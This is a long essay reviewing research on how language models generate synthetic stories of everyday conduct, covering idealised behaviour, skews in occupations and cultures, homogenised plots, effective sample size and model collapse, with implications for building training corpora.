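A builder could test the two explanations in an afternoon using norms that most people break. On a road where most drivers exceed the limit, a generator that favours the ideal should write drivers who keep to the limit, while one that repeats the most common outcome should have nearly everyone speed. The result would affect the remedy. If the generator repeats the most common outcome, it may be enough to ask it for a distribution of outcomes and sample from that. If it favours the ideal, that distribution may be skewed towards the ideal too.

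One technique along these lines is verbalized sampling, in which a prompt asks the model for several possible responses with a probability for each. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find adding this one simple sentence to prompts makes AI models*, this makes the output of models such as GPT-4 and Claude more varied without retraining. The more varied scenes may still be unrealistic.

When asked for averages, GPT-4 estimated that 67 percent of students cheat on an exam and that a person swears 80 times a day. People in the earlier study guessed 33 percent and about nine times. Neither set of figures is a measurement, so GPT-4 may be right. Either way, a model can evidently give unflattering statistics about people and still favour the inspiring teacher as its example.

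### Base models are better at predicting long games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well base and aligned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. They compared 120 pairs, each with a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round.

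Each model was given the rules and a person's game so far, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to "accept" or "reject" with the person's actual choice. In each comparison between two models, the winner was the one whose predictions correlated better with the human choices. A comparison counted only if both models gave most of their probability to valid answers in that game and at least one predicted people reasonably well, which left 235 comparisons. Base models won 213 of them. Two further tests used games played once and choices between lotteries, where the decisions had no history.

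| | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games, each played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. Once players have a history, they retaliate, return favours and lose trust, and the base models predicted this better. Aligned models did no better when told to predict what a human would do. The prompt format didn't explain the gap either, since base models still won about five times as often when both models in a pair received the same format. The base models' advantage also grew with model size.

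Shapira and colleagues conclude that preference training makes a model describe how people should act instead of how they do. But they use "normative" to mean both conduct that the people rating a model's answers would approve of, such as cooperation, and the textbook solution of a game, in which each player makes the best reply to the other's choice. These meanings conflict in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where the textbook solution is for both players to betray each other. The aligned models' predictions were closer to the textbook solutions, and people's choices in those games were also fairly close to them. This is clearer evidence that training moves models towards simple, standard answers than towards virtuous ones.

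Scoring by correlation also misses whether a model's predictions are too high overall, because it measures only whether they rise and fall with people's choices. A model that overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points in every case would score as well as one without that error. The base models' higher scores therefore don't show that they would estimate a violation rate correctly, which is the most important figure for a rebalancing corpus.

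Still, the distinction between first meetings and long acquaintance is useful for thinking about mundane conduct. Dana and the other customers at the pharmacy are strangers, and people in such places mostly do what they should, so an aligned model may describe them well. Two colleagues who have shared a desk for a year are more like the players in a repeated game. One may refuse to lend a charger because the other kept it last time. An aligned model may leave out such grudges, much as simulated conversations tend to avoid conflict. Both points are inferences from games with money at stake, and predicting a player's choice is a different task from writing a scene.

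### What a base model costs

A base model is hard to steer, though it may seem the natural choice for a builder who wants to show people as they are. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, base models put around 90 percent probability on valid answers when the prompt ended in a fragment of structured data for them to complete, but below 10 percent when it had a looser ending. A story is more natural for a base model to continue than a decision in a game, but the builder still can't just tell it that Dana should join the queue and that nobody should remark on it. The builder has to write an opening that makes this likely, generate many continuations and throw most of them away.

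Base models also tend to write lower-quality text. They imitate everything in their training text, so the story about an errand at the pharmacy may turn into an advertisement or a murder story. Developers of closed models generally don't release base versions, which is why all 120 pairs in the comparison were open models. Anyone generating this text must therefore often choose between a weaker base model and a stronger aligned one.

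A base model's most serious drawback is that it learns from the text the corpus is supposed to correct. If its characters refuse small requests as often as people in existing text do, adding its scenes will not change the overall refusal rate, however many there are. An aligned model with more agreeable characters would lower the rate, but might lower it too far.

So neither kind of model should decide how often people break a norm. A simple program can choose each outcome at random, using a measured rate, so that about 21 in every 100 scenes call for an unmet request. The generator then writes each scene to fit the chosen outcome. An aligned model is probably the better writer here because it follows instructions. The refusals it writes may still be too gracious, with an apology and a promise to help next time, so a base model's rougher continuations would be useful for comparison. The excess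 politeness hardly matters in scenes between strangers, but for colleagues, neighbours and families, the base model's continuations may be worth the extra filtering.

### When idealised text is what the builder wants

One argument for leaving the idealism in is that most people want an assistant that behaves well, and few care whether it knows exactly how often strangers refuse to hold a bag. The documents about well-behaved AIs that improved models' conduct did not need to be accurate about how often AIs misbehave.

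Bear and Knobe also suggest that people may learn what is right from what seems normal. They cite research in which children who heard that a group always eats orange berries inferred that eating another kind would be wrong. If a model makes the same inference, scenes in which everyone returns a borrowed charger might teach it that people should do so, even if no character says so. It is uncertain whether models do this, and most of the children's studies concerned arbitrary conventions, whereas a model has already read a great deal about returning borrowed things.

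The argument works best for norms that people nearly always keep. If one person in 200 pushes into a queue, a corpus in which nobody does understates the rate by half a percentage point, and no user will notice. The argument also works for text that is openly about ideals, such as a code of conduct for pharmacists, because it isn't meant to describe how often pharmacists follow the code.

Synthetic text about norm-following fails when it presents perfect conduct as ordinary life and the norm is one that people often break. For small requests, the error would be 21 percentage points. Suppose a user writes that a colleague has twice refused to swap shifts and asks whether the colleague dislikes her. A model that predicts nearly everyone will agree will treat two refusals as strong evidence of hostility, although they may be very weak evidence. Idealised text can make a model's judgements of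 real people too harsh as well as too trusting. Such text would also be a poor basis for simulating customers or planning how many staff a ticket hall needs, since both must account for people being late, distracted and occasionally rude.

A developer who wants a model to have both good conduct and accurate beliefs about people can write some characters as exemplary and others as typical. Assistants seem to adopt the behaviour of characters who resemble them, so a pharmacist can be patient and honest in every scene, while the customers forget their prescriptions and sometimes push in, at the rates observers have recorded. The model may then overestimate how well pharmacists behave. That is a much smaller error than overestimating how well everyone behaves, and the developer can reduce it by giving the exemplary role to a librarian in one scene and a bus driver in the next.

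## Whose lives appear in generated stories

Someone writing a few scenes by hand can easily choose a librarian for one and a bus driver for the next. Someone building a corpus of a million scenes will probably let the model that generates them choose the characters, settings and activities. But that model learned about people from the same selective writing that the corpus is supposed to correct.

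The method could be circular, because a generator may leave out the same lives that human writers leave out. Suppose writers almost never describe a night cleaner who borrows a colleague's trolley and puts it back. A generator trained on their writing will give such scenes a very low probability, so a developer who asks it for stories about ordinary life will get few of them or none. Such scenes will then be rare or missing in both the human text and the synthetic text meant to fill the gap, and a model trained on the two will have little chance to learn from them.

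Violation rates escape the circle if they come from measurements. But nobody can order a scene they haven't thought of.

### Rare scenes and missing ones

If a generator writes some kind of scene too rarely, weighting can correct the frequency. Each scene of that kind gets a weight of *p* / *g*, where *p* is the kind's share of real life and *g* is its share of the generated text. For example, a kind that makes up 10 percent of life and 2 percent of the generated text gets a weight of 5.

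There are no examples to weight when *g* is zero, and when *g* is tiny, the weighted total is correct but depends on only a few examples.

In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) applied weights of this sort to personas, which are short descriptions of people for a model to role-play. A Llama model wrote over 160,000 personas from people's blog posts, Reddit posts and tweets. A model then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, and Hu and colleagues compared the answers with those of a million real people. Each persona's weight was how common its answers were among the real people divided by how common they were among the personas. Keeping the 70 percent with the highest weights, and sampling again from those, brought the set much closer to the real population.

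But this procedure can choose only among people who post. It counted only Reddit posts with at least 300 characters and two comments, and it excluded anyone with fewer than six usable posts. The finished set could contain the right proportion of anxious people and still have nobody who works nights and never writes online, and the personality scores wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Who gets cast as an ordinary person

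Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, asked eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families to invent characters for simulated group chats. Each model produced at least 1,100. Another model sorted the characters into the International Labour Organization's occupational groups, and its labels matched human labels for 83 of the 100 characters sampled.

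| | Share of world employment, 2023 | Share of generated roles | Share of occupation words in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7 to 6.4% | 1.7% |
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6 to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |

Elementary workers include cleaners, labourers, kitchen helpers and street vendors. DeepSeek Chat had the lowest share of them, at 0.7 percent of 1,100 roles, or about eight people. To restore the true share by weighting, a builder would have to count each of them 57 times, and those eight invented people would then represent two fifths of the world's workers.

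The prompt had already asked for identities that were "ordinary, common, diverse" and followed real social distributions. This request plainly wasn't enough. It may have helped a little, but there was no version without it to compare against.

World employment is a harsh standard, however, because the stories seem to be set in a rich country, where far fewer people farm and more have professional jobs. One of the invented people, for example, is a marketing coordinator in the suburbs of a mid-sized city. That setting would explain part of the gap, but not why cleaners and kitchen helpers are so scarce, since every rich country has plenty of them.

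Bian and colleagues attribute the skew to reporting bias. They counted occupation words in Google's corpus of books, and the resulting shares, in the table's last column, are much closer to those in the models' stories than to world employment. This is suggestive, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Books are one part of the training data, and a novel can describe a farm for a whole chapter without using a job title. The share of characters who are professionals also ranges from about a quarter to nearly two thirds across models, so something besides the books they were all trained on must affect it.

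### The part of the day that goes missing

A corpus can also leave out activities. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, whose participants report how they spent a day. The models received each person's age, gender, race, education and income, then divided the 1,440 minutes of that person's day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else.

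The real people spent an average of 349 minutes on everything else, while the models gave it much less time, often almost none. The models also tended to use round numbers of hours, and produced nearly the same day for people of different races and marital statuses.

The time left after work, leisure and sleep presumably goes mostly to housework, shopping, travel and looking after other people. It includes Dana's trip to the pharmacy and most queues and bus rides. A generator that planned its characters' days like this would skip much of the time in which people follow norms among strangers.

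The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. They had to describe a typical day, whereas each survey response covers one particular day, and at least a quarter of the respondents did no work on theirs. Real days would therefore vary more even if the models described typical days perfectly. Qi and colleagues also found some of the largest discrepancies among married respondents, but the prompt they printed doesn't say whether the person is married, so the models had little way to account for it. The shortage of time for everything else is harder to dismiss, although the prompt told the models to maximise happiness, which favours leaving out chores such as laundry.

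### Asking for what people leave out

Image captions show the circularity problem on a small, measurable scale. Kamath and colleagues looked for four kinds of information that people rarely put in captions because it seems obvious or irrelevant: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They estimated that in a web collection of about two billion captions, 0.1 percent described relative position and 0.2 percent described what happened before or after.

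GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for another model, LLaVA-1.5. That text was somewhat better, but only 1.4 percent of it described an absence and only 0.6 percent described what came before or after, so GPT-4 had largely left out the same kinds of information.

More data of the same kind didn't help much. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion image–caption pairs. Scale didn't improve performance on position or on before and after, and it helped very little on absence. It did help with counting, the kind of information that captions included most often. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help. This is because if people everywhere leave something out, it will also be missing from a larger collection of what they write. Some commercial models did far better, but their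 developers haven't disclosed the training data. GPT-4o scored 95 percent on before and after but 22 percent on absence, slightly below chance.

Asking for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues paid participants to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them taken from existing datasets.

| What the instructions asked for | Relative position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
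|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (COCO) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Counts and positions (LLaVA-1.5) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Counts and positions (PixMo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| All four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The figures are numbers of captions out of 100. People evidently could describe absences and sequences, but didn't until asked. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. When participants had to write at least 50 words with no specific instructions, they mentioned number and position about twice as often, but none of their 50 captions mentioned an absence or a sequence.

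Training on more counting examples improved a model slightly. LLaVA-1.5 initially scored 49.8 percent on counting. After further training on data with counting in 39 percent of the examples, the same share that the new instructions had produced, it scored 54.4 percent. The same amount of ordinary data raised its score to 50.7 percent. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, so nobody has yet trained a model on captions written to the new instructions.

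This suggests that requests for a corpus of everyday conduct should be specific. Asking for "a hospital cleaner at five in the morning, sharing one trolley between two floors" names something the generator has left out, which asking for "ordinary and diverse" stories does not. The builder can't rely on the generator to list such requests, because its list would probably have the same gaps as its stories. An official classification of occupations or the activity codes of a time-use survey would be a better source, since statisticians have to classify every job and every hour, including the dull ones.

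A generator may not respond as well as the participants did, because they could see what they were describing. A model asked for details it can't supply may invent them. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 also asked GPT-4 for counts and positions, but only about half of the passages with number words involved real counting of something in the image, and many of the others gave a wrong number.

### Wrong details in the right place

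*TALES* shows that models writing stories set in India lack some relevant knowledge and fail to use some that they have. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. Each of 108 annotators read five stories set in a place they knew well. They found misrepresentations in 88 percent of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people averaged about one more misrepresentation than stories set in big cities.

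Many errors concern everyday life. In stories from a preliminary round with GPT-4, a school bus conductor sells a child a paper ticket, and someone takes a quick dip in a well that would hold drinking water. Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, although serving meat there would violate religious custom. This last kind of error is especially bad for a corpus about norms, because the story shows people breaking a norm as if it were routine. A labeller that also didn't know the custom would count the scene as compliance.

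Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 questions, such as which of three dishes people don't usually serve at a wedding. The models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in the Indian languages. Each model did about as well on questions drawn from its own errors. So a model can often state a fact that it failed to use in a story, much as it can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce. Questions are easier than stories because they single out the relevant detail, and some offer a choice of answers. Even so, the result is a reason to have a model check its own scenes one detail at a time. Builders need another source for the facts that models get wrong, which are roughly a quarter or more.

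A generator can also avoid errors by being vague. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, 3.5, but also mentioned the fewest local foods, places and customs. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned nearly twice as many and made only 3.9 errors per story. Its stories also got the highest ratings for relatability. Models can therefore be fairly accurate without being vague, and newer ones may well do better.

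Asking a model for a story about a named culture tends to produce what outsiders notice about that culture. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories have fjords and girls who meet spirits in the forest. The researchers point out that a model trained on a local newspaper might connect a fjord with ferries, factories and fishing, which are settings where Norwegians wait in line and clock in for work. *Fabula* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a writer asked for a Muslim character and got a Muslim name but no other change to the story.

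### Skews that books don't explain

There is less evidence on class, and it comes from invented profiles instead of stories. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) gave models a name and asked for details of the person's life. Across 1,000 profiles with men's and women's names, gpt-4o-mini made nobody upper-class and about three quarters middle-class. Command R+ made 90 percent of people upper-class when the prompt described them as White. Class bias seems to vary between models, so a builder could not use the same correction for every generator.

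In the same study, gpt-4o-mini described 93 percent of the men as gay or bisexual. This may be reporting bias, because writers rarely mention that a man is heterosexual. A model that has to supply an orientation then draws on the texts that state one.

Other skews are the opposite of those in the training text. Books and web pages mention men more than women in most jobs, but *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that in models' stories about 106 occupations, women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only 5. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. The share of workers who were White was on average about 31 percentage points too low, while the share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 points too high. Further training of the base model probably accounts for some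 of this, as it seemed to for OLMo.

The circularity argument is right that generators have gaps, but a builder can't predict all of them from what books leave out. Finding the rest requires counting who appears in the generator's output.

Quotas correct only the traits they cover. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), the researchers matched 310 invented people to the main occupational groups in the census for England and Wales and had GPT-4 write each biography. They didn't specify gender, and of the 302 people whose gender they could identify, 200 were men and 102 were women. They also included retired people to match the census but told the model to keep everyone under about 60, so the retired people were all too young.

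### Nice people in nice jobs

The group chats that Bian and colleagues simulated show the other distortion, the drift towards ideal behaviour. In 4,400 conversations with 2 to 32 participants, copies of a model played different people and took turns discussing a set topic. The simulated chats were more positive than human ones, with fewer words of disagreement and negation, and successive remarks were more alike in meaning. Subjects raised in the first few turns kept coming back. For example, after somebody mentioned a park, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less cheerful and less repetitive, and on one of the two comparisons o3's tone was indistinguishable from people's. In a test with Llama 3.1, among groups of more than five, larger groups were more positive.

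The human chats came from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who talked in pairs. Some had to work an invented personality into the conversation, and others had reading material on several subjects to discuss. Both tasks encourage people to change the subject. The models were given the set topic again at every turn, with instructions to stay silent if they had nothing relevant to add. These instructions could explain much of the difference in how long topics lasted. The comparison may understate the difference in tone, since strangers paid to chat are probably more polite than colleagues or relatives.

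Bian and colleagues trace the positive tone to preference data, the scored answers that developers use to train models to respond in ways people like. In two such datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback, high-scoring answers were more positive than low-scoring ones and closer in meaning to the prompt. Bian and colleagues connect this closeness with the repetition in the chats, although a good answer naturally resembles its question. As with the books, the evidence is correlational. UltraFeedback's scores came from AI models, so only PRISM is direct evidence of what people prefer.

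One generated story can easily contain both distortions. Suppose a builder asks for an ordinary morning and gets this invented example:

> Claire, a marketing coordinator, stopped for coffee before her nine o'clock meeting. The line was long, but people chatted as they waited. When a student found he had left his wallet at home, the woman behind him paid, and he promised to do the same for someone else.

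Writers describe people like Claire far more than the person who cleaned the café at five, so the generator does too. This inherited omission affects who is in the scene and where it takes place. The generator also adds idealism to how everyone behaves. Nobody sighs or looks at a phone instead of moving up in line, and when someone forgets a wallet, a generous stranger helps.

The narrow range of jobs and the excessive politeness have to be corrected separately. If the builder replaces Claire with a man who loads lorries overnight, the generator may still have his supervisor thank him warmly for returning a scanner. If the builder asks for worse manners, somebody may push into the queue, but it will still be full of people on their way to meetings.

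The biases from source text and from training a model to be agreeable can partly cancel out in a count of broken norms. If most writing about warehouses concerns accidents and disputes, a generator will learn an exaggerated rate of trouble there, and its training to be agreeable will lower that rate. The total might be close to the real one even though neither the quarrels nor the kindness in the stories resembles what happens on an ordinary shift.

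## Why generated stories resemble one another

A dataset builder could correct the jobs, the manners and the violation rate and still end up with a hundred thousand versions of one scene. Suppose one customer in 200 pushes in, matching the true rate, but every scene has five strangers in a short line while an elderly man counts coins at the counter, and whoever pushes in is a man in a suit who apologises at once. A model trained on these scenes would learn the right rate and very little else. The scenes include nobody who keeps a place for a friend, and no shop where people remember who came in last instead of forming a line. The model might even learn to predict good behaviour only when someone is counting coins.

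*Homogenization* means that generated texts resemble each other more than human texts do. They can be alike in wording, plot, characters or moral, and texts that are alike in one of these may differ in the others. A story set in a Leeds pharmacy and one set in a Lyon bakery may have no phrase in common, yet in both a tired customer thinks about jumping the queue and decides against it. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity is meaningful only relative to a chosen context, and notes that a model can use a wide vocabulary while conveying the same meaning each time. For a corpus about conduct, the variety that matters is in who follows which norm, with whom, and what makes following it easy or hard.

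### Lighthouses and average plots

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by four developers, using bare requests such as "Write a story". Half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

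Reporting bias doesn't explain this, because the words are also rare in web text. OLMo 3, one of the four models, was trained on 78,958 stories after pretraining. Only 3,053 of them contain any of the eleven words, and fewer are lighthouse stories, since the list includes "baker" and "mayor". Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment training favours the safest stories in a collection full of fan fiction and adult content, but they didn't test this. A dataset builder who asks for stories set in a pharmacy won't get lighthouses, but the stories may then resemble one another in whatever details the request leaves open.

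Plots are harder to compare than words. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, each with two short stories people had posted in response, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. A judge then read one story and decided which of two others was more similar to it in the story it told. If all writers' stories were equally alike, each of the two would be chosen half the time.

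Human readers judged 100 of these sets. When a model had written the first story, they chose another model's story over a human's 91 percent of the time. When a person had written it, they still chose the model's story 73 percent of the time, though there were only 11 such sets. Thennal D K and Hatzel also ran an automatic method on 53,240 sets, comparing themes, actions and outcomes. It matched the readers' choices 82 percent of the time. For most models, a second story by the same model won 74 to 90 percent of its comparisons, while a second human story won only 31 percent.

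The finding that human stories are closer to a model's than to each other is what one would expect if models write something like the average story. When points scatter around a centre, most of them are nearer to the centre than to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret the results for the largest models this way. The smallest models' stories resembled one another but were not close to the human ones.

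The human stories are an important control because answers to the same prompt naturally have a lot in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an earlier study of sameness within and between models, used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the similarity the earlier study measured comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that. Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison avoids this problem. It compares each model with many human writers, and a single novelist would repeat themselves too, but the comparison is still relevant to a builder who uses one generator, because the whole corpus then comes, in effect, from one writer.

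Thennal D K and Hatzel tried two common fixes, but neither solved the problem. First, they showed the models all the earlier stories for a prompt, including other models' stories, and told them to write something as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, on three versions of a small OLMo model. Only the version without preference training changed much. Its second story won 99 percent of comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and 77 percent at 1.0.

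### Characters who learn something in the queue

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for the training stage at which the variety disappears. They cut off published stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them: the base model and the model after each of three stages of further training. They compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. The figures below are for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

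| | Human author | Base model | After all further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

A fall in conflict may suit a corpus in which hardly anything goes wrong. But the fully trained model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a free self-publishing site, so its stories about a hospital laundry and a law firm would probably sound alike too. It also moved from topic to topic in more even steps than human authors, who linger on one topic and then jump to another. Incidental compliance depends on that kind of wandering, as when Dana's place in the queue comes up only because she is looking at cough drops.

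The base model isn't a neutral starting point either, since its stories contained more than twice as much conflict as the human-written ones and varied far more in style. The prompt may explain part of the difference between the base model and the later versions, because the base model received only the story's opening while the others also received an instruction to continue.

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories that eight models wrote to matching prompts. Most of the human stories ended with something about the protagonist unresolved, while most of the generated ones settled everything. Generated protagonists were also more likely to change during the story and to stand for an idea. Even in generated stories about home and family life, 48 percent of protagonists stood for an idea.

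The models were fairly old and mostly small. One of them, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, also did the classifying, using categories on which human experts agreed only moderately. But model size made almost no difference to the results, so the pattern may not be limited to small models.

Ending with a lesson is a matter of taste in most fiction, but it is a fault in a scene of mundane norm-following, where nothing is supposed to happen. The pharmacy story would end with Dana realising that ten minutes in line were her first rest all week. The queue would then be the point of the story, and a model trained on thousands like it might learn to treat waiting one's turn as an occasion for personal growth. Asking for a page from the middle of a longer work, instead of a complete story, might help because the page would not need an ending, but none of these studies tried that.

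### What a hundred thousand similar stories are worth

A standard statistical formula puts a number on the cost of sameness. Suppose someone uses *N* documents to estimate an average, such as how long people wait before they complain. If the documents are independent and each has variance σ², the average has variance σ² / *N*. If every pair of documents has the same correlation *r*, the variance is σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) / *N*. The number of independent documents that would give an equally precise estimate is therefore

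effective size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*).

| Documents | *r* = 0.0001 | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 500 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 990 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 999 | 100 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, 100,000 documents have an effective size of about 100, and so do a million. The effective size can never exceed 1 / *r* because the correlation comes from something all the documents share, here the generator's habits. Writing more scenes averages out the random differences between scenes but doesn't change those habits.

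The values of *r* are illustrative, since none of the studies here measured it for conduct, and *r* also varies by feature. If a program decides at random which scenes contain a broken norm, those outcomes are uncorrelated, so 100,000 scenes convey the violation rate as precisely as 100,000 independent observations would. The same scenes might convey only as much about people's reasons for pushing in as 100 independent observations would, so a corpus can have an accurate violation rate and still teach a model little else.

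Real corpora also contain clusters of similar stories, whereas the formula assumes that every pair is equally alike. Suppose a builder sends 1,000 different requests and collects 100 stories for each, with a correlation of 0.5 between stories from the same request and none between the rest. Applying the formula within each group gives a total effective size of about 1,980. One story per request would give an effective size of 1,000, so the other 99,000 stories add only about 980.

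A learner does much more than estimate averages, so the formula doesn't measure how much grammar or vocabulary it picks up. A builder also can't take *r* from a similarity score, which measures something else and depends heavily on the baseline, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. There are cruder counts of repetition. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) reports that only 10.9 percent of the 2.51 billion tokens in one medical corpus carried information found nowhere else in it. In that case, the software copied the same patient narrative into many entries, which a story generator wouldn't do.

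### Generators that learn from generated stories

Sameness can also build up over time, because generated stories end up in the training text of later generators. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) solves a simple case exactly. A model learns the word frequencies in a text and produces a new text of *M* words, from which the next model learns. A word with frequency *p* is absent from the new text with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*.

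The same arithmetic applies to scenes if the generator draws them independently. Suppose one scene in 10,000 shows a night cleaner returning a borrowed trolley. A batch of 10,000 scenes then has a 37 percent chance of containing no such scene. The scene's expected share stays constant from round to round, but once a batch omits it by chance, a model that learns only from that batch can't produce it again.

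Replacing less of the text slows the loss. If each round replaces a tenth of it, the random change in a word's share has a hundredth of the variance it would have under full replacement, but only 12 percent of the original text would remain after 20 rounds. Adding generated text without replacing any keeps all of the original, although the original becomes a smaller share of the total.

In Riis's models, text that re-enters the record without any test of quality also gradually loses its longer patterns, while a filter that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can preserve them. A realism filter for everyday scenes could bring in outside information by checking them against recorded conduct, but if it rejects whatever looks unusual, it will remove the cleaner faster than chance would. Riis's models only count short sequences of words, and Riis doesn't claim that large language models follow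 the same equations.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a loop of this kind on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, equally divided among 28 professions. They then had the model complete biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained it on the results. They repeated this for five rounds, discarding the previous round's text each time.

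| | After human text | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women in recognising professions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Perplexity (lower means more predictable text) | 16.1 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| General knowledge test | 42.1% | 42.0% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The gap between how well the model recognised men and women in the same profession widened, following existing associations such as nurses being women. Proskurina and colleagues stress that this bias grew while perplexity improved, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have missed it. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable, so the improvement means little. A warning was clear in the general knowledge test by the third round. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked in the second round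 and was nearly back to its starting value by the fifth. Stereotypes can therefore grow in such a loop, but not steadily. The conduct shown in generated stories could drift in a similar way if a generator slightly favoured, say, women who apologise.

All of these rounds replaced the earlier data, which is the worst case. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, reports that degradation is inevitable when models train on synthetic text alone, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from an idealised mathematical model that even 1 percent of real data makes a qualitative difference. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) acknowledges that the most dramatic failures often come from unrealistic experiments that replace all the data, but warns that subtler distortions remain. By contrast, *Context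 Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These findings are compatible because a model's errors can stop shrinking and still stay within limits.

A rebalancing corpus adds to human text, so it shouldn't cause a collapse by itself. But this protection depends on having human text about the same subject. There is plenty about small requests, while there may be almost none about the night cleaner. A later generator would then learn about her from synthetic scenes alone, which is close to full replacement. The scenes that most need adding are therefore also the most exposed to this kind of drift.

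### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving a model something different to write about works better than telling it to be different. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories that each included five given objects. In their companion study, near-duplicates rose from 38 to 71 percent without the objects. NormDial's staged prompting also produced more varied dialogues. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity, so the failure of "write something different" shouldn't be taken as evidence that prompts in general fail.

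Two characters taken at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3 percent of the time, about what one would expect if the model chose evenly among 14 names. Banning each model's 20 most-used names cut this to about 1.6 percent, but other names, such as Hemlock, then became common, and the share of names in the English stories that were real people's names fell from 52 to 20 percent. In another method, the model left blanks for the names and proposed several sets to fill them, and a program chose among the sets using a running count of names already in the corpus. This cut the rate of shared names to 0.4 percent, and 44 percent of the names in the English stories were real. A corpus builder could keep similar counts of why people are waiting or what excuse they give for refusing. Each feature would need its own count, because changing the names barely affected how similar the stories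 were.

Using several generators helps a little. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained Llama models on answers written by people, by one Llama model, or by several models from different developers. They then measured how predictable the trained models' answers were to the original Llama. For the smaller model, perplexity was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after several and 2.68 after human answers, against 1.30 without this training. Using several sources therefore prevented the narrowing but raised perplexity far less than human text did. The single source also came from the same model family as the models being trained, so some of the benefit may have come from using text from other families, not from the number of sources. Models from different companies also repeat many of the same story elements, such as lighthouses, so a builder shouldn't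 expect four generators to provide four times the variety.

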